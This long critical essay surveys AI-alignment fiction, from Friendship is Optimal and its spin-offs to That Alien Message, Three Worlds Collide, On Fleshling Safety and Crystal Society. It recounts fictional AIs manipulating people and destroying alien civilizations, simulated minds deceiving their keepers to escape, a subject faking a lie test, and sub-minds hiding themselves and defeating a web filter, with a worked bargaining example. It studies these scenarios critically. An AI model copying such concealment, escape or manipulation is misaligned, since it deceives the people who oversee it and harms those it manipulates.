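Most readers rated the novella highly, but they disagreed about whether it depicts a good future. Of its 485 ratings on Goodreads, 81 percent are four or five stars. The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote in *MLP* that readers split evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a horrifying dystopia. He describes the typical reaction as being that Equestria would be hell, but better than the world we live in.

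One Goodreads reviewer insists that the story describes a utopia and Equestria is far better than almost any future we could plausibly expect. Another compares it to the drugged contentment of *Brave New World*. A third finds the outcome good by utilitarian standards but instinctively bad, and guesses that a Catholic might feel the same about the futures transhumanists usually hope for. TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal* records that some people needed to be told that Iceman intended cosmic horror.

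The case for utopia is fairly strong if you look only at people who emigrated. They don't fall ill or grow old. Hardly any of them get bored in hundreds of millions of years, partly because they can ask CelestAI to remove the boredom. She lets some people die if they ask and she is convinced that death would satisfy their values, whereas Prime Intellect did not let Caroline die. CelestAI is also much better than the other AIs in the story. "Friendship is Optimal", a forum post also titled after the story, on the forum for Alistair Young's Eldraeverse science fiction, calls humanity absurdly lucky compared with everyone else who experiments with building gods, but adds that a well-designed AI would have tighter consent rules and ethical constraints.

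The emigrants' happiness may be real, but they can't tell from it whether Hanna got CelestAI's goal right. CelestAI needs permission to edit their minds, but not to choose what they see. If a pony worried about what was happening to the rest of the universe, she could show him a comforting picture. Hanna, who emigrates and becomes Princess Luna, cares a great deal about not having made a terrible mistake, and CelestAI can satisfy that value whether or not Hanna made one.

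The case for utopia leaves out the other species entirely. By any ordinary moral standard, the destruction of every other alien civilization within reach outweighs a great deal of happiness for humans and one six-limbed alien species. Several readers who defend Equestria concede this. One calls the ending a dystopia for almost every other species in the universe, and another describes Equestria as the nicest nursing home in the universe. A reviewer in 2016 called the ending both the greatest genocide imaginable and the creation of countless utopias. That is the most accurate description of it, and much of the disagreement arises because readers can reach either verdict, depending on whose lives they consider.

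It also makes *Friendship is Optimal* a harsher story than "Failed Utopia #4-2", where the AI upsets billions of people but kills very few. One Goodreads reviewer recalls Yudkowsky saying that he would have made Equestria more obviously flawed, for example by giving the ponies limited lifespans. The reviewer thought this would have made the warning clearer but the story shallower, which seems right. If Equestria were unpleasant, readers would learn only to avoid unpleasant futures and would not have to ask what they would overlook in exchange for a pleasant one.

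### The Optimalverse

Iceman gave other writers permission to use his setting, which they call the Optimalverse, and created a group on FIMFiction for their stories. He also wrote rules that fill in points the novella leaves open.

Chatoyance, an established author on the site, wrote one of the best-known of these stories, *Caelum Est Conterrens* (roughly "heaven is terrifying"). Its heroine, Síofra, is a middle-aged woman who loves the game and has to work out what permanent emigration would mean and whether she can trust the AI that offers it. The story starts with an ordinary player's first evenings and includes pages from an invented user manual. Some readers of the early chapters were most unsettled by small kindnesses, such as the game pronouncing Síofra's name correctly without being taught and CelestAI telling her when to go to bed.

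Readers disagree about whether the pony is the same person as the human who emigrated. CelestAI destroys the brain and runs a copy. Some readers conclude that everyone who emigrates is dead, and that the copies don't worry about it because CelestAI has edited them. Other Optimalverse authors try to avoid this by having her move the mind one neuron at a time while the brain stays awake, although the emigrant forms no memory of it. Defenders of this method compare the gap in memory to sleep, which nobody regards as death. But unlike an emigrant, a sleeping person wakes in the same brain, so the comparison works only for readers who already think the brain itself doesn't matter.

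Philosophers have not settled the question, but the answer does not affect the plot. The copy meets CelestAI's programmed definition of a human, so she would go on uploading people even if every one of them died in the process. Living forever adds a further difficulty, because a mind of fixed size can be in only a finite number of states. Over unlimited time, it must either repeat itself or grow into something larger. Síofra would have to ask whether she is still the same person after a billion years, not only on her first morning as a pony.

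A commenter worried that Chatoyance would change CelestAI's personality to suit her plot. Iceman replied that CelestAI could speak differently because she would adapt her voice to each listener, and he accepted the criticism that his own novella had failed to show this. He asked only that CelestAI follow her programming to its logical conclusion. This lets dozens of authors give her whatever charm they like and still write a somewhat consistent character, as long as her kindness always serves her goal.

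*Always Say No*, by another fan author, Defoloce, is about refusing to emigrate. As TV Tropes' *Fanfic / Friendship Is Optimal* summarizes it, civilization has all but collapsed and most people have already gone. CelestAI recruits Greg, a former American soldier, to reach people who now want to emigrate but need help. Greg helps them but refuses to go himself. The story's title is sound advice under Hanna's rule, because a single yes is final. But Greg's refusal does little harm to CelestAI, who loses one mind, perhaps only for a while, and gets all the minds he brings her. He keeps his humanity and still helps to empty the world, which is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes to stay independent of a superintelligence by declining its offers.

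Other characters try to stop her. In *Veritas Vos Liberabit*, which Skyros (2015) published on the novella's third anniversary, Ryan Szilard suspects that Hofvarpnir is working on a general AI. He gets caught up in a conflict and learns things about himself he would rather not have known. He shares his surname with Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction and tried to keep research on it secret.

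CelestAI can predict people, often lets them think they are winning, and likes plans that benefit her however they turn out. Unlike an opponent of a bomb project, a saboteur working against her therefore cannot take a success at face value, because she may have wanted him to succeed. One chapter opens with a passage from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who wrote that you can know what to do only once you know which story you are part of, a practical problem for somebody in Szilard's position.

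A Goodreads reviewer who often rereads the novella says the spin-offs vary a good deal in quality but cover nearly every choice a person could make, from emigrating at once to holding out until the end. She ranks *The Law Offices of Artemis, Stella & Beat* and Chatoyance's story among the best. Judging by its title, the former is about lawyers. They could still have work in paradise, because an AI that satisfies people's values has to keep supplying disputes to those who value winning arguments.

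### Iceman changes his mind

In November 2023, a day before the novella's eleventh anniversary, Iceman posted *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*. He called the novella a product of its time and rejected the account of AI he had based it on, writing that "Nothing looks like CelestAI!"

By that account, which he associated with MIRI, an AI has a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome. For each possible action, the AI multiplies each outcome's number by the probability that the action leads to it, adds up the results, and then takes the action with the highest total. Somebody gives the AI a goal, which it extends to new situations in ways that people would reject. It then works out that it could achieve more by repeatedly improving itself. Iceman described the fiction and theory that grew from this as a "cinematic universe" full of formal decision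 theory and machines that simulate each other's choices.

He then compared it with real systems. He wrote that neither AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, nor GPT, the language model behind ChatGPT, has a utility function of that kind. He did not count even AutoGPT as an agent in MIRI's sense, though that 2023 program has a language model plan and carry out a series of tasks. He also pointed readers to Quintin Pope, a researcher who had written a long set of objections to Yudkowsky.

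His argument rests partly on *gradient descent*, the method engineers use to train these systems. They run the system on an example, measure how far its output is from the one they want, and slightly adjust millions or billions of internal numbers to reduce the error, repeating this a vast number of times. Nobody writes a goal in a sentence for the machine to extend. A system that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing might pick up human habits and assumptions, including many that Hanna would have forgotten to list.

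AlphaGo is a slightly weaker example than Iceman suggests. It is very good at choosing moves likely to lead to a win, but it deals only with positions on a board, and nothing in that task would lead it to seek a second computer. Iceman's objection is strongest against the step from a well-defined task to goals about the whole world, a step he had simply assumed for CelestAI.

His remark about agents has proved less accurate. By 2026, AI companies were selling systems that plan long tasks, use other software and work for hours with little supervision. Iceman was right that engineers wouldn't write utility functions for such systems, but the systems can pursue a goal persistently without one.

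### What a machine understands and what it cares about

A separate objection to stories like this one is that modern AI does not interpret requests so literally. If you gave a language model the wish from "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", it would take it to mean that you want your mother alive.

The simplest version of the objection is that an AI that does not understand the instruction "be friendly" is too stupid to be dangerous, and one that does understand it can just follow it. Yudkowsky and his defenders say that critics have misread them, and give the answer he added to the essay in 2024, that understanding an instruction is separate from wanting to follow it.

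*Friendship is Optimal* supports their account of the argument as it stood in 2012. Like the AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2", CelestAI understands what her creator intended. She could surely predict that Hanna would be appalled by the destruction of alien civilizations, but she destroys them anyway.

A stronger version of the critics' objection is that Hanna had to define "human" and "consent" herself, before CelestAI was clever enough to help, whereas today's developers have a system that understands ordinary language long before it is powerful enough to take over anything. They can use that understanding in training. *Constitutional AI Alignment* describes one method, in which developers write a short list of principles, including one to choose the response that is "as harmless and ethical as possible". A language model interprets the principles, and its judgments provide the rewards that train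 a model to follow them. With this method, Hanna could have used the word "consent" without defining it and relied on the language model to exclude a yes given while drunk.

Whether this solves the problem depends on which motives the training produces, because different motives can lead to the same behavior during training. One model might answer kindly because it cares about people, and another because it cares about getting a high score from the judge. They would be hard to tell apart until the second found a way to get high scores without being kind.

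In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the case for danger without assuming that anyone programs an AI's goals, as Hanna does. They argue that developers grow AIs by gradient descent rather than designing them, and cannot choose what goals they end up with. Iceman's point that nobody writes utility functions does little to weaken this argument. By its logic, CelestAI is in one way too optimistic, because Hanna got a machine that cared about human values, plus an odd requirement about ponies, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anybody could control an AI's goals that well.

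Their critics can reply that training has produced systems that are helpful in a wide range of situations, and that a goal that matches human wishes across millions of varied examples is less likely to contain a gap like Hanna's than one that fits in a sentence. Companies also train AI on human writing and sell it to human customers, so if a future system ends up with strange goals, those goals may well be about people. That would make something like CelestAI more likely than a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The two sides now mostly agree that machines can understand human intentions, but disagree about how far training will make a much more powerful machine act on them. The good behavior of today's systems is some evidence for the optimists, but nobody has yet been able to test whether it would continue in a machine that could safely ignore its makers.

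Even a machine that cared about Hanna's intentions would sometimes face questions on which she had none. She had probably never considered whether a creature with six limbs and a familiar kind of brain should count as human, or whether people can consent to something when the one asking has planned their whole month to make them agree. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligence will probably have options that people could never have imagined, and that human concepts will fit those options awkwardly at best. He cannot give an example, since a human would have imagined any option he described. Instead he supposes that ants once had the chance to align humans with the ants' interests, and writes the memoirs of the humans who resulted. None of the ants' attempts is completely satisfactory.

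## That Alien Message, Three Worlds Collide and On Fleshling Safety: humans and aliens in the machine's place

Conitzer uses ants to get people to picture themselves as a superintelligence that someone else failed to align. Yudkowsky had already reversed the roles this way in "That Alien Message" (2008), where humanity is the fast mind inside someone else's computer. In "Three Worlds Collide" (2009), aliens take the part of the powerful, well-meaning machine. In "On Fleshling Safety" (2025), humans are again the dangerous creation, and two robots argue over what humans would turn out to want.

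### Half a billion years in three days

*That Alien Message*, which Yudkowsky posted in May 2008, is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One day, stars begin to change, one every second, each brightening or dimming by a factor of exactly 256. People record the changes as ones and zeros. The changes stop after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits.

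The sequence roughly repeats every 16,384 bits, so people arrange it as a grid. After years of work, two theories remain. One treats the grid as a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step under a fixed rule. To guard against theories fitted to the data afterwards, the scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. A second grid arrives ten years after the first, and its first 128 bits rule out the automaton theory. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate.

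The grids are frames of a video. Humanity lives in a simulation, and the tentacled creatures running it are trying to teach it to say "rock". People conclude that these outsiders are not very bright, which is alarming because the outsiders can adjust the stars. The humans pretend to be stupid themselves, talk the outsiders into giving them internet access, and send disguised orders to laboratories. Finally, they pay an unsuspecting outsider to mix vials that arrive in the mail, which produces the first of several generations of tiny machines.

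From the first conversation, this takes three of the outsiders' days and half a billion human years. Three days contain 259,200 seconds, so one second outside lasts about 1,900 years inside, and humanity runs roughly 60 billion times as fast as its captors. The other rates follow:

| Outsiders' time | Human time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1/190 second | 10 years | The wait between two frames |
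| 5 minutes | 580,000 years | People learn the outsiders' network protocols |
| 30 minutes | 3.5 million years | People study the outsiders' psychology and win internet access |
| 3 days | 500 million years | The whole escape |

For most of this time nearly everyone is frozen, and nine geniuses run the planet. Even so, when an outsider hesitates for one second, the nine get about 17,000 person-years to prepare for what he says next.

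Yudkowsky's moral is about data more than speed. People had told him that finite observations limit how much anyone can deduce. He agreed, but thought the limit was far higher than they imagined. Each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so *n* bits could in principle pick out one possibility from 2<sup>*n*</sup> equally likely ones. Even if the first frame is so repetitive that it compresses to a hundredth of its length, it still holds about 42,000 bits.

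Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more weight. A program *L* bits long starts with a weight of around 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so a theory that takes a thousand bits to write down needs roughly a thousand bits of evidence. No real computer could do this, but Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

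That qualification is necessary because Einstein's theory and Newton's differ by something like one part in a billion for a falling apple. No webcam could detect that difference, so the video gives no reason to prefer Einstein's theory. Relativity could stay on the list of hypotheses only because it is fairly simple.

One early reader made a related objection, that a video of a falling rock might come from any number of alien species and so reveals little about the psychology of whoever filmed it. Another pointed out that the people in the story decode the signal so well because they grew up in a rich world of their own. Both are good objections if the AI knows only what its webcam shows it, but they matter less if it has read much of the internet, where people describe their own psychology at length.

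The role reversal in "That Alien Message" effectively changes whose side the reader is on. A plan to deceive one's keepers and build secret machines sounds sinister when an AI makes it, but sensible when humanity does. Yudkowsky doesn't have to explain why humanity wants to get out, because any reader would want the same. An AI would need a goal that escape would serve. Instrumental convergence suggests that many goals would do, but the humans' motive in the story comes from human nature, so the story is much better support for a claim about what a fast mind *could* do than for a claim about what it would want.

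### Good means eating children

*Three Worlds Collide*, an eight-part novella from early 2009, establishes at the start that AI never worked. Its human explorers have faster-than-light ships but no superintelligence, and they meet two alien species beside an exploded star.

The first aliens are crystalline creatures whose greeting says, in a rough machine translation, that the humans have not attacked and "therefore you eat babies". *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* explains how their ancestors came to value this. They farmed early, penned their young together and had far more young than they could feed. A tribe did better if it culled its children, but each parent did better by sparing its own, so the tribes punished merciful parents as traitors. Honor and friendship later grew out of the same emotions. Only about one child in a hundred survives, and the others, who can talk, scream as they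 are eaten.

The Babyeaters' word for "good" literally means eating children, and their symbol for "wrong" also means mercy. They could have changed their biology to have one child each but chose not to. When an officer asks whether humans could convince them that they are mistaken, the Ship's Confessor, who guards the crew's sanity, gently says that he doesn't think it works that way. The ship's expert on alien psychology adds that success might be worse, because the Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness and would exterminate themselves if they came to see the practice as a terrible wrong.

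Yudkowsky wrote *Three Worlds Collide* to illustrate points about "naturalistic metaethics", the project of explaining what moral words mean using only facts about the natural world. He thinks the Babyeaters have no false belief that evidence could correct, and that they know what humans mean by "good" but care about something else. The story applies the orthogonality thesis to aliens whose values have a history. A philosopher who believes in moral truths that bind every rational mind could reply that the Babyeaters have overlooked one, and a fictional species can't settle that dispute. The novelist Peter Watts, reviewing the unfinished serial in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, enjoyed how much trouble the crew have saying *why* eating babies is wrong.

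The second species, the Superhappies, is far more powerful than humanity and wants to abolish suffering. The Superhappies see humans much as humans see the Babyeaters, because human parents let their children feel pain and even think it is good for them. They propose a compromise in which all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat only infants too young to be conscious, and humans would lose pain and much of what goes with it. The Superhappies would adopt some of the other species' values, including a version of baby-eating.

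Until then the crew had been considering how to stop the Babyeaters by force. Anyone who approves of that has to explain why the Superhappies shouldn't do the same to humanity. The Superhappies, who have better weapons, would reject the obvious answer that human pain matters less than the screams of children.

The two endings resolve that question differently. Before posting them, Yudkowsky set his readers a puzzle and said the first ending would count as the true one if they didn't solve it. In the "Normal Ending" humanity accepts, and crowds on Earth wait for the Superhappies to come and end their sorrows. In the "True Ending" the Confessor stuns Akon, the ship's leader, and takes command, which his office forbids. The crew return to the colony system of Huygens and blow up its star, which cuts the only route by which the Superhappies could reach Earth. Humanity keeps its capacity for pain,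 but the explosion kills a great many people, including evacuees, many of them children, whose ships don't get out in time.

The Superhappies resemble a nearly aligned AI because they want much of what people want. They are kind and honest, and they would rather bargain than fight. But their idea of a good life leaves out something that some humans would die to keep. They will listen to every objection and still impose that life on humans, much as the AI on Mars separates Stephen from his wife despite his objections. They are better than most machines in this fiction in that they offer to change themselves as well, whereas CelestAI never considers becoming a little more human.

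Many readers thought the Normal Ending was the better one. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a fan wiki page, calls this one of the most common reactions and treats it as a failure because it undermines the author's intent. That judgment is too harsh. If everyone recoiled from the Superhappies' offer, the Confessor's choice would be easy and the novella would show only that people should resist monsters. Readers who side with the Superhappies are also right that the people who die at Huygens in the True Ending never agreed to die for other people's right to suffer.

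### Who gets the iridium

*On Fleshling Safety: A Debate by Klurl and Trapaucius* takes its heroes from *The Cyberiad*, Stanisław Lem's comic tales of two robot constructors named Trurl and Klapaucius. It is 23,000 words long, and one reader remarked that Lem made his points much more briefly. Yudkowsky wrote in a preface that it is best considered nonfiction in a fictional frame.

Trapaucius once seeded a planet with a simple self-copying chemical to see whether soft creatures could arise without a designer. On a visit 20,000 years ago, he found "fleshlings" making bows and arrows. Klurl wants to go there at once, with the ship's expensive shields up, in case they now have nuclear weapons. Trapaucius finds this absurd. He says fleshlings are too weak to crank a centrifuge, die before they could learn every skill involved, and have brains that run at a ten-millionth of a robot's speed. Klurl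 replies that a fleshling who wanted a bomb would look for ways around these obstacles, such as using tools and dividing the labor. Even at that speed, fleshlings could have taken about 60 trillion mental steps in sequence over 20,000 years.

They then argue about whether the fleshlings would be friendly. Robots build their children with *korrigibility*, an instinct to accept correction from whoever made them, which is close to corrigibility but not identical. Trapaucius caused the fleshlings to exist, so he expects them to let him rewrite their goals and give him their precious metals. He begins by expecting half and soon expects nearly everything. His main arguments are:

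- A creator determines what a thing is for, so wanting what your creator wants is the simplest way for a mind to work.
- Young fleshlings who ignore their parents walk off cliffs, so natural selection had the same reason to install korrigibility as a robot parent has.
- He has seen children obey their parents. Some disobey, but fleshlings can't multiply large numbers reliably either, so the exceptions are probably errors.

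Klurl answers that natural selection keeps whatever happened to reproduce, without foresight and without ever aiming at korrigibility. Many different instincts would make a child listen to its parents some of the time, and he suggests a mixture of love, imitation and respect. These would look like korrigibility in a family, but they would not make a human obey a stranger in a spaceship who asked for iridium. Korrigibility seems simple to Trapaucius because robots have a short word for it, but the word stands for many kilobytes of code in his own head.

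Klurl uses the example of foxes that live on rabbits to show how hopes distort such predictions. Trapaucius expects the foxes to evolve restraint so that the rabbits don't run out, as a sensible designer would arrange, but the populations often crash. When experimenters selected whole groups for slow growth, some animals limited the population by eating one another's young. The Babyeaters in "Three Worlds Collide" (2009) resemble a civilization that evolved from such animals.

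Klurl admits that selection favors some kind of deference, but asks how strongly it favors korrigibility over everything else that would work about as well. If korrigibility is *k* times as likely as each of *n* rivals, its probability is *k*/(*k* + *n*). An advantage of ten to one over each of a thousand rivals gives it a chance of about 1 percent, while an advantage of a trillion to one over each of ten rivals makes it nearly certain. This is the best part of the dialogue because it shows what the two sides would have to measure. One reader called it the clearest statement of the disagreement he had seen and asked for real numbers, which nobody has for an AI.

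The robots arrive and find thousands of nuclear missiles, and religions whose followers say they would do anything their Creator asked. Each robot claims the evidence supports him. They kidnap Karissa Sivar, a woman who has read about experiments on language models, and order her to give true and false answers to sums while they measure her body. She tenses her muscles and raises her voice for the false ones, hoping the robots will mistake these for her usual signs of lying. Then she advises them to leave all their data on Earth and come back later, and they do.

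Humans use the data to build an AI. Just before the AI becomes superintelligent, a device buried in a mountain destroys all life on Earth. Trapaucius had unknowingly planted the device billions of years earlier, because hidden circuits in every robot prevent anyone from creating a superintelligence that might threaten the robots' society. He returns to find ash and is annoyed that he can no longer win the argument.

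### Klurl's lucky guesses

The longest dispute in the comments was about whether Yudkowsky had cheated. One reader complained that Klurl is right by coincidence. Of everything fleshlings might have become, Klurl mentions nuclear weapons, markets, love and respect. Yudkowsky could pick these because he lives on Earth, but Klurl has no way of knowing that any of them will appear. The reader wrote a parody in which a character worries that a random number generator will produce 8,888,888,888, scoffs at his friend's reasons for doubting it, and turns out to be right. He considered Yudkowsky's story a case of generalizing from fictional evidence.

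Another commenter replied that Klurl says only that Trapaucius is too confident, and admits he made no exact forecast. Real examples also have an advantage over invented ones, since nobody can object that love or nuclear weapons might be impossible. The commenter granted that the coincidence is bad storytelling and might lead some readers to think outcomes are more predictable than they are. The critic was not satisfied, because Klurl acts on his guesses and keeps benefiting from them.

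Each has a point about a different part of the dialogue. The missiles make Klurl look wise without giving the reader any reason to think that a visitor to the Stone Age should have expected them. But Klurl's claim about motives is based on a real case. Natural selection favored children who listened to their parents, yet it did not produce people who would let any creator rewrite their values on request. This refutes the view that rewarding obedience must produce a mind that wants to obey. It is only one case, though, and not a perfectly clear one. One reader thought that if an alien proved it had created us and asked for a tenth of our iridium, we would give it some, and a few people would volunteer to have their values edited.

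Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that he was answering effective altruists who believe that training an AI to behave well gives it a reason to have good motives. Another commenter thought he had answered too weak a version of the opposing view, because people who trust current language models rarely claim, as Trapaucius does, that obedience is natural to every mind. They argue that training can draw on what a model has already learned from human writing, a point also made against *Friendship is Optimal*, and they think the result is inexact but good enough. The commenter compared this to Newton's theory of gravity, which is slightly wrong but was good enough to land people on the Moon.

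Reversing the roles makes this claim hard to see, because natural selection had no human writing to start from and could not examine a half-finished mind and adjust it. AI developers can do both, which might give the motives they want a much larger advantage over the rivals in Klurl's formula. Yudkowsky uses Karissa to warn against relying on such examinations, since a subject who understands the test can fake the result. But Karissa had her own goals, and years of practice at imagining how to hide them, before the robots questioned her. Developers can begin testing a model while it is too weak to hide anything, though its motives may change during training.

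## Crystal Society: a novel told by one part of an artificial mind

The artificial mind in Max Harms's *Crystal Society* (2016) has the same advantage over the people examining it that Karissa has over the robots, who can measure her body but have to guess at her intentions. Scientists want to build a single consciousness in a robot named Socrates, but they get several minds sharing one body, each with its own goal. The minds hide how many they are because they expect the scientists would rewrite or delete them if they found out.

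One of them, Face, narrates most of the book. Her goal is to understand humans and be adored by all of them. The story is set in 2039, when automation has put hundreds of millions of people out of work. An alien ship is in orbit after a fourteen-year flight, and its computers broadcast warnings that humans are perverts. Socrates runs on a crystal computer far too advanced for humans to have made. Harms, now a researcher at MIRI, gave the novel away for free and has said he put very little effort into releasing it.

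### An economy inside one robot

Face calls the other minds her siblings. Each is devoted to its own Purpose, the novel's word for a goal, but they all have to act through the same robot body. Wiki wants knowledge, and Safety protects the body and the minds inside it. Growth wants more skill and power. Vista wants to observe whatever the robot can sense, while Dream cares about creativity. Heart, like Face, generally wishes people well.

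The siblings ordinarily confer before the body acts. They also have a currency called *strength*. According to one Goodreads reviewer, a sibling that helps another receives strength from it in gratitude, and can spend that strength to buy a favor, move the body at once without conferring, or force another sibling to sleep for a while.

This gives selfish minds a reason to be useful to each other. It also lets them act on how much each one cares, since a sibling with little at stake can trade its turn to one with a lot. But a sibling that has run out of strength may lose even if it cares intensely. An early reviewer thought the system resembled some theories of mental fatigue, perhaps because using strength now leaves less for later.

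The siblings keep their deals because they have to go on dealing with one another. Suppose breaking a deal brings a sibling a one-time gain, but the others then refuse to trade with it. If trade is worth *b* in each later round, and each round has a probability *d* of being followed by another, the lost trade is worth *bd*/(1 − *d*). With *b* at 1 and *d* at 0.9, the loss is 9, so cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is larger than that. With *d* at 0.5, the loss falls to 1. A sibling that expects to take permanent control of the body next week therefore has little reason to keep its promises now.

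The siblings can also form coalitions, and several together could delete an unpopular sibling. A silent extra sibling, the Advocate, exists to stop them. The siblings still keep secrets from one another. One reviewer suspected that Growth used its internet access for projects the others knew nothing about, that Dream and Vista joined forces against it for that reason, and that Heart gave away the robot's presence on a space shuttle. The reader has to guess at much of this because Face can see little more of her siblings' thoughts than the scientists can see of hers.

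The other siblings made Face because they needed someone to deal with humans. The same reviewer found this an odd choice for clever minds, arguing that a temporary helper who had to keep persuading the others to retain it would have served them better than a permanent equal. The reviewer added that they could also have given it an interest in all intelligent life, which would have been useful with aliens overhead. The reviewer partly excused them because the Advocate was not yet there to protect a new sibling from deletion.

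But the mistake suits the book, because the siblings have repeated their makers' error. They wanted somebody to manage the humans, and a mind that craves human adoration will usually do that well. But Face wants adoration for its own sake, and will still want it when the others no longer have a use for it.

### Getting past the web filter

The scientists filter Socrates's internet access, but the siblings eventually defeat the filter. A bargaining example shows how minds with such different goals could agree to do this. The two plans and all the numbers are illustrative. A positive number is the most strength a sibling would give up to have the plan go ahead, and a negative number is the least it would accept as compensation if the plan does.

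| Sibling | Bold plan | Cautious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | +9 | +7 |
| Wiki | +8 | +6 |
| Face | +6 | +5 |
| Safety | −12 | −4 |
| Total | +11 | +14 |

Safety strongly opposes the bold plan because the scientists might notice it. The other three could still get Safety to agree by giving it 13 units, for example 5 each from Growth and Wiki and 3 from Face. Growth would then be ahead by 4, Wiki and Face by 3 each, and Safety by 1.

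The cautious plan is better for nearly everyone. Safety now needs only 5 units from the others to come out 1 ahead. If Growth and Wiki pay 2 each and Face pays 1, Growth still comes out 5 ahead, and Wiki and Face 4 each. The group can therefore choose the cautious plan without any of them becoming less selfish.

The other three could also use force. If putting Safety to sleep takes 11 units, they can carry out the bold plan and share a gain of 12, slightly less than the 13 they would share under the cautious plan. If it takes only 8, they would share 15, and Safety would lose its say. Peace among the siblings depends on none of them becoming strong enough to subdue another using few units.

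The scientists have no part in the siblings' negotiations. Losing control of Socrates might harm them badly, but each sibling considers that harm only as a risk to its own goal. *Crystal Society* therefore gives a good reason to doubt that an AI with many goals would be safer than one with a single goal. The siblings do restrain each other, but only for the siblings' benefit. Even Safety protects the robot, not the people around it. Heart might speak up for humans, but it would have to give something up for influence, as every sibling does.

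### Wanting love without caring

Readers of *Friendship is Optimal* mostly see CelestAI from outside, through the people she is trying to persuade. *Crystal Society* shows the AI's reasoning as it happens. Face doesn't need to defend her goal, because she treats it as the obvious reason to do anything. She describes what would serve it, and each step tends to make sense once you have accepted the one before. You can read for pages without asking whether she ought to succeed, as you might with a burglar in a heist film.

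This works on readers. One reviewer hoped the AI would escape unharmed and felt low at every setback, although he could see how cold and calculating it was. HPMOR Podcast, which recorded much of the book as audio, went further in its *(CS 4) Production Notes*, which opens with the question "Face is basically doing nothing wrong here, right?" The writer finds Face's honesty about social life refreshing. In the writer's view, evolution and society gave us our feelings partly as a way to influence each other, and Face openly studies those feelings and uses them to get what she wants.

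The same writer adds, a little defensively, that they have plenty of emotions and really like other people. Someone who likes people can learn how flattery works and still feel bad about using it on a lonely friend. Face knows how flattery works, but she has no such feeling to hold her back. Readers can easily miss this because she talks about humans all the time in her narration.

Almost immediately after the siblings defeat the filter, Face creates dozens of profiles on dating apps. She courts people under false identities and hires actors when they want voice or video calls. A reviewer who had been rooting for her called this "kind of monstrous" but thought she meant well, since she wanted these people to feel fulfilled.

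That is generous to Face, whose Purpose gives her a reason to make people happy only as long as happy people adore her. If someone would be better off meeting a real partner and never hearing from Face again, a person who cared about him would leave him alone, but Face would gain nothing from that. CelestAI at least has to satisfy what people value, even if she chooses the method. Face's goal covers only how people feel about her, so she could in principle meet it even if their lives were going badly.

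The same subject caused a small argument on LessWrong when a user who was halfway through the novel recommended it in an early post, *AI Fiction Crystal Society*. Commenters hardly discussed the book. Some accused the poster of "reputation farming", which means doing low-effort things to make people think well of you. One added that he probably ought to do it deliberately, as long as nobody noticed. Face could have given the same advice, though in humans the wish to be liked usually competes with other wishes.

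### Mars and the war between the siblings

The second book, *Crystal Mentality* (2017), starts with Face fleeing Earth in a hijacked alien ship. She heads for Mars, whose colonists left Earth to escape its high-tech decadence and don't want an android. Meanwhile the siblings fight for control of the body. In terms of the bargaining example, the gains from using force now outweigh the losses. Growing intelligence also means the winner gains far more, because whoever controls the body can decide what it becomes.

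One reader particularly admired Face's account of an *ontological crisis*, which happens when a mind learns that the world is not made of the things its goal refers to. If Face came to think of a human as a pattern of information, she would have to decide whether an uploaded copy counts, and whether a million copies who adore her count a million times. Hanna's definition of a human caused a similar problem when CelestAI reached other stars, but *Crystal Society* narrates the problem from the point of view of the mind that has to reinterpret its goal.

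The second book is darker than the first, and its main character is much less like a person. One reviewer praised it for getting readers to cheer for both the villain and the heroine's death. Another missed following the schemes as they unfolded, because Face now tends to report them afterward. The third book, *Crystal Eternity*, finishes the story. One reader of all three felt that the first had built a new world in his mind, while the other two only told him what happened next.

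### Minsky's agents and the personas of language models

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, proposed in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small agents, none of which has a mind of its own. In his best-known example, a child builds a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder relies on simpler agents that find a block, grasp it and put it in place. Another agent, Wrecker, acts to knock the tower down. Both serve a larger agency for playing, which competes with the agencies for eating and sleeping. If the conflict between Builder and Wrecker lasts too long, it weakens the agency above them, and the child may wander off to eat.

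The siblings in Harms's novel also share a body and compete to direct it, but each of them can talk, plan, lie and make contracts. One hostile reviewer, who gave up after about a sixth of the book, complained that Harms explains an artificial mind by filling it with more artificial minds and so avoids the original problem. This is a sound objection to a theory of intelligence. Minsky's agents are simple because he wanted to explain how thinking could arise from parts that don't think. Harms instead takes thinking for granted and asks what several thinkers with different goals would do if they could not get away from each other.

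Strength more closely resembles a mechanism in machine learning, and a reviewer wondered whether Harms had based it on something that learning algorithms do. In the computer scientist John Holland's *classifier systems* of the 1970s and 1980s, simple rules use what Holland also called strength to bid for the right to act, and they pass their bids to the rules that prepared the way for them. The rules ultimately earn strength when the whole system does well at its task, which trains them to serve a goal set from outside. The siblings earn strength by pleasing each other, which does not push them towards what the scientists want.

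Minsky also tried fiction, publishing *The Turing Option* with the novelist Harry Harrison in 1992. A chapter that Minsky drafted for it introduces a robot called Robin, who greets a visitor it does not remember and infers that they must have met recently, because its long-term memories stop a month ago. The reader learns about Robin's mind from what it says aloud, as the scientists in *Crystal Society* have to do with Socrates. Harms narrates from inside Socrates's mind, so the reader can compare what Socrates says with what its parts have agreed to hide.

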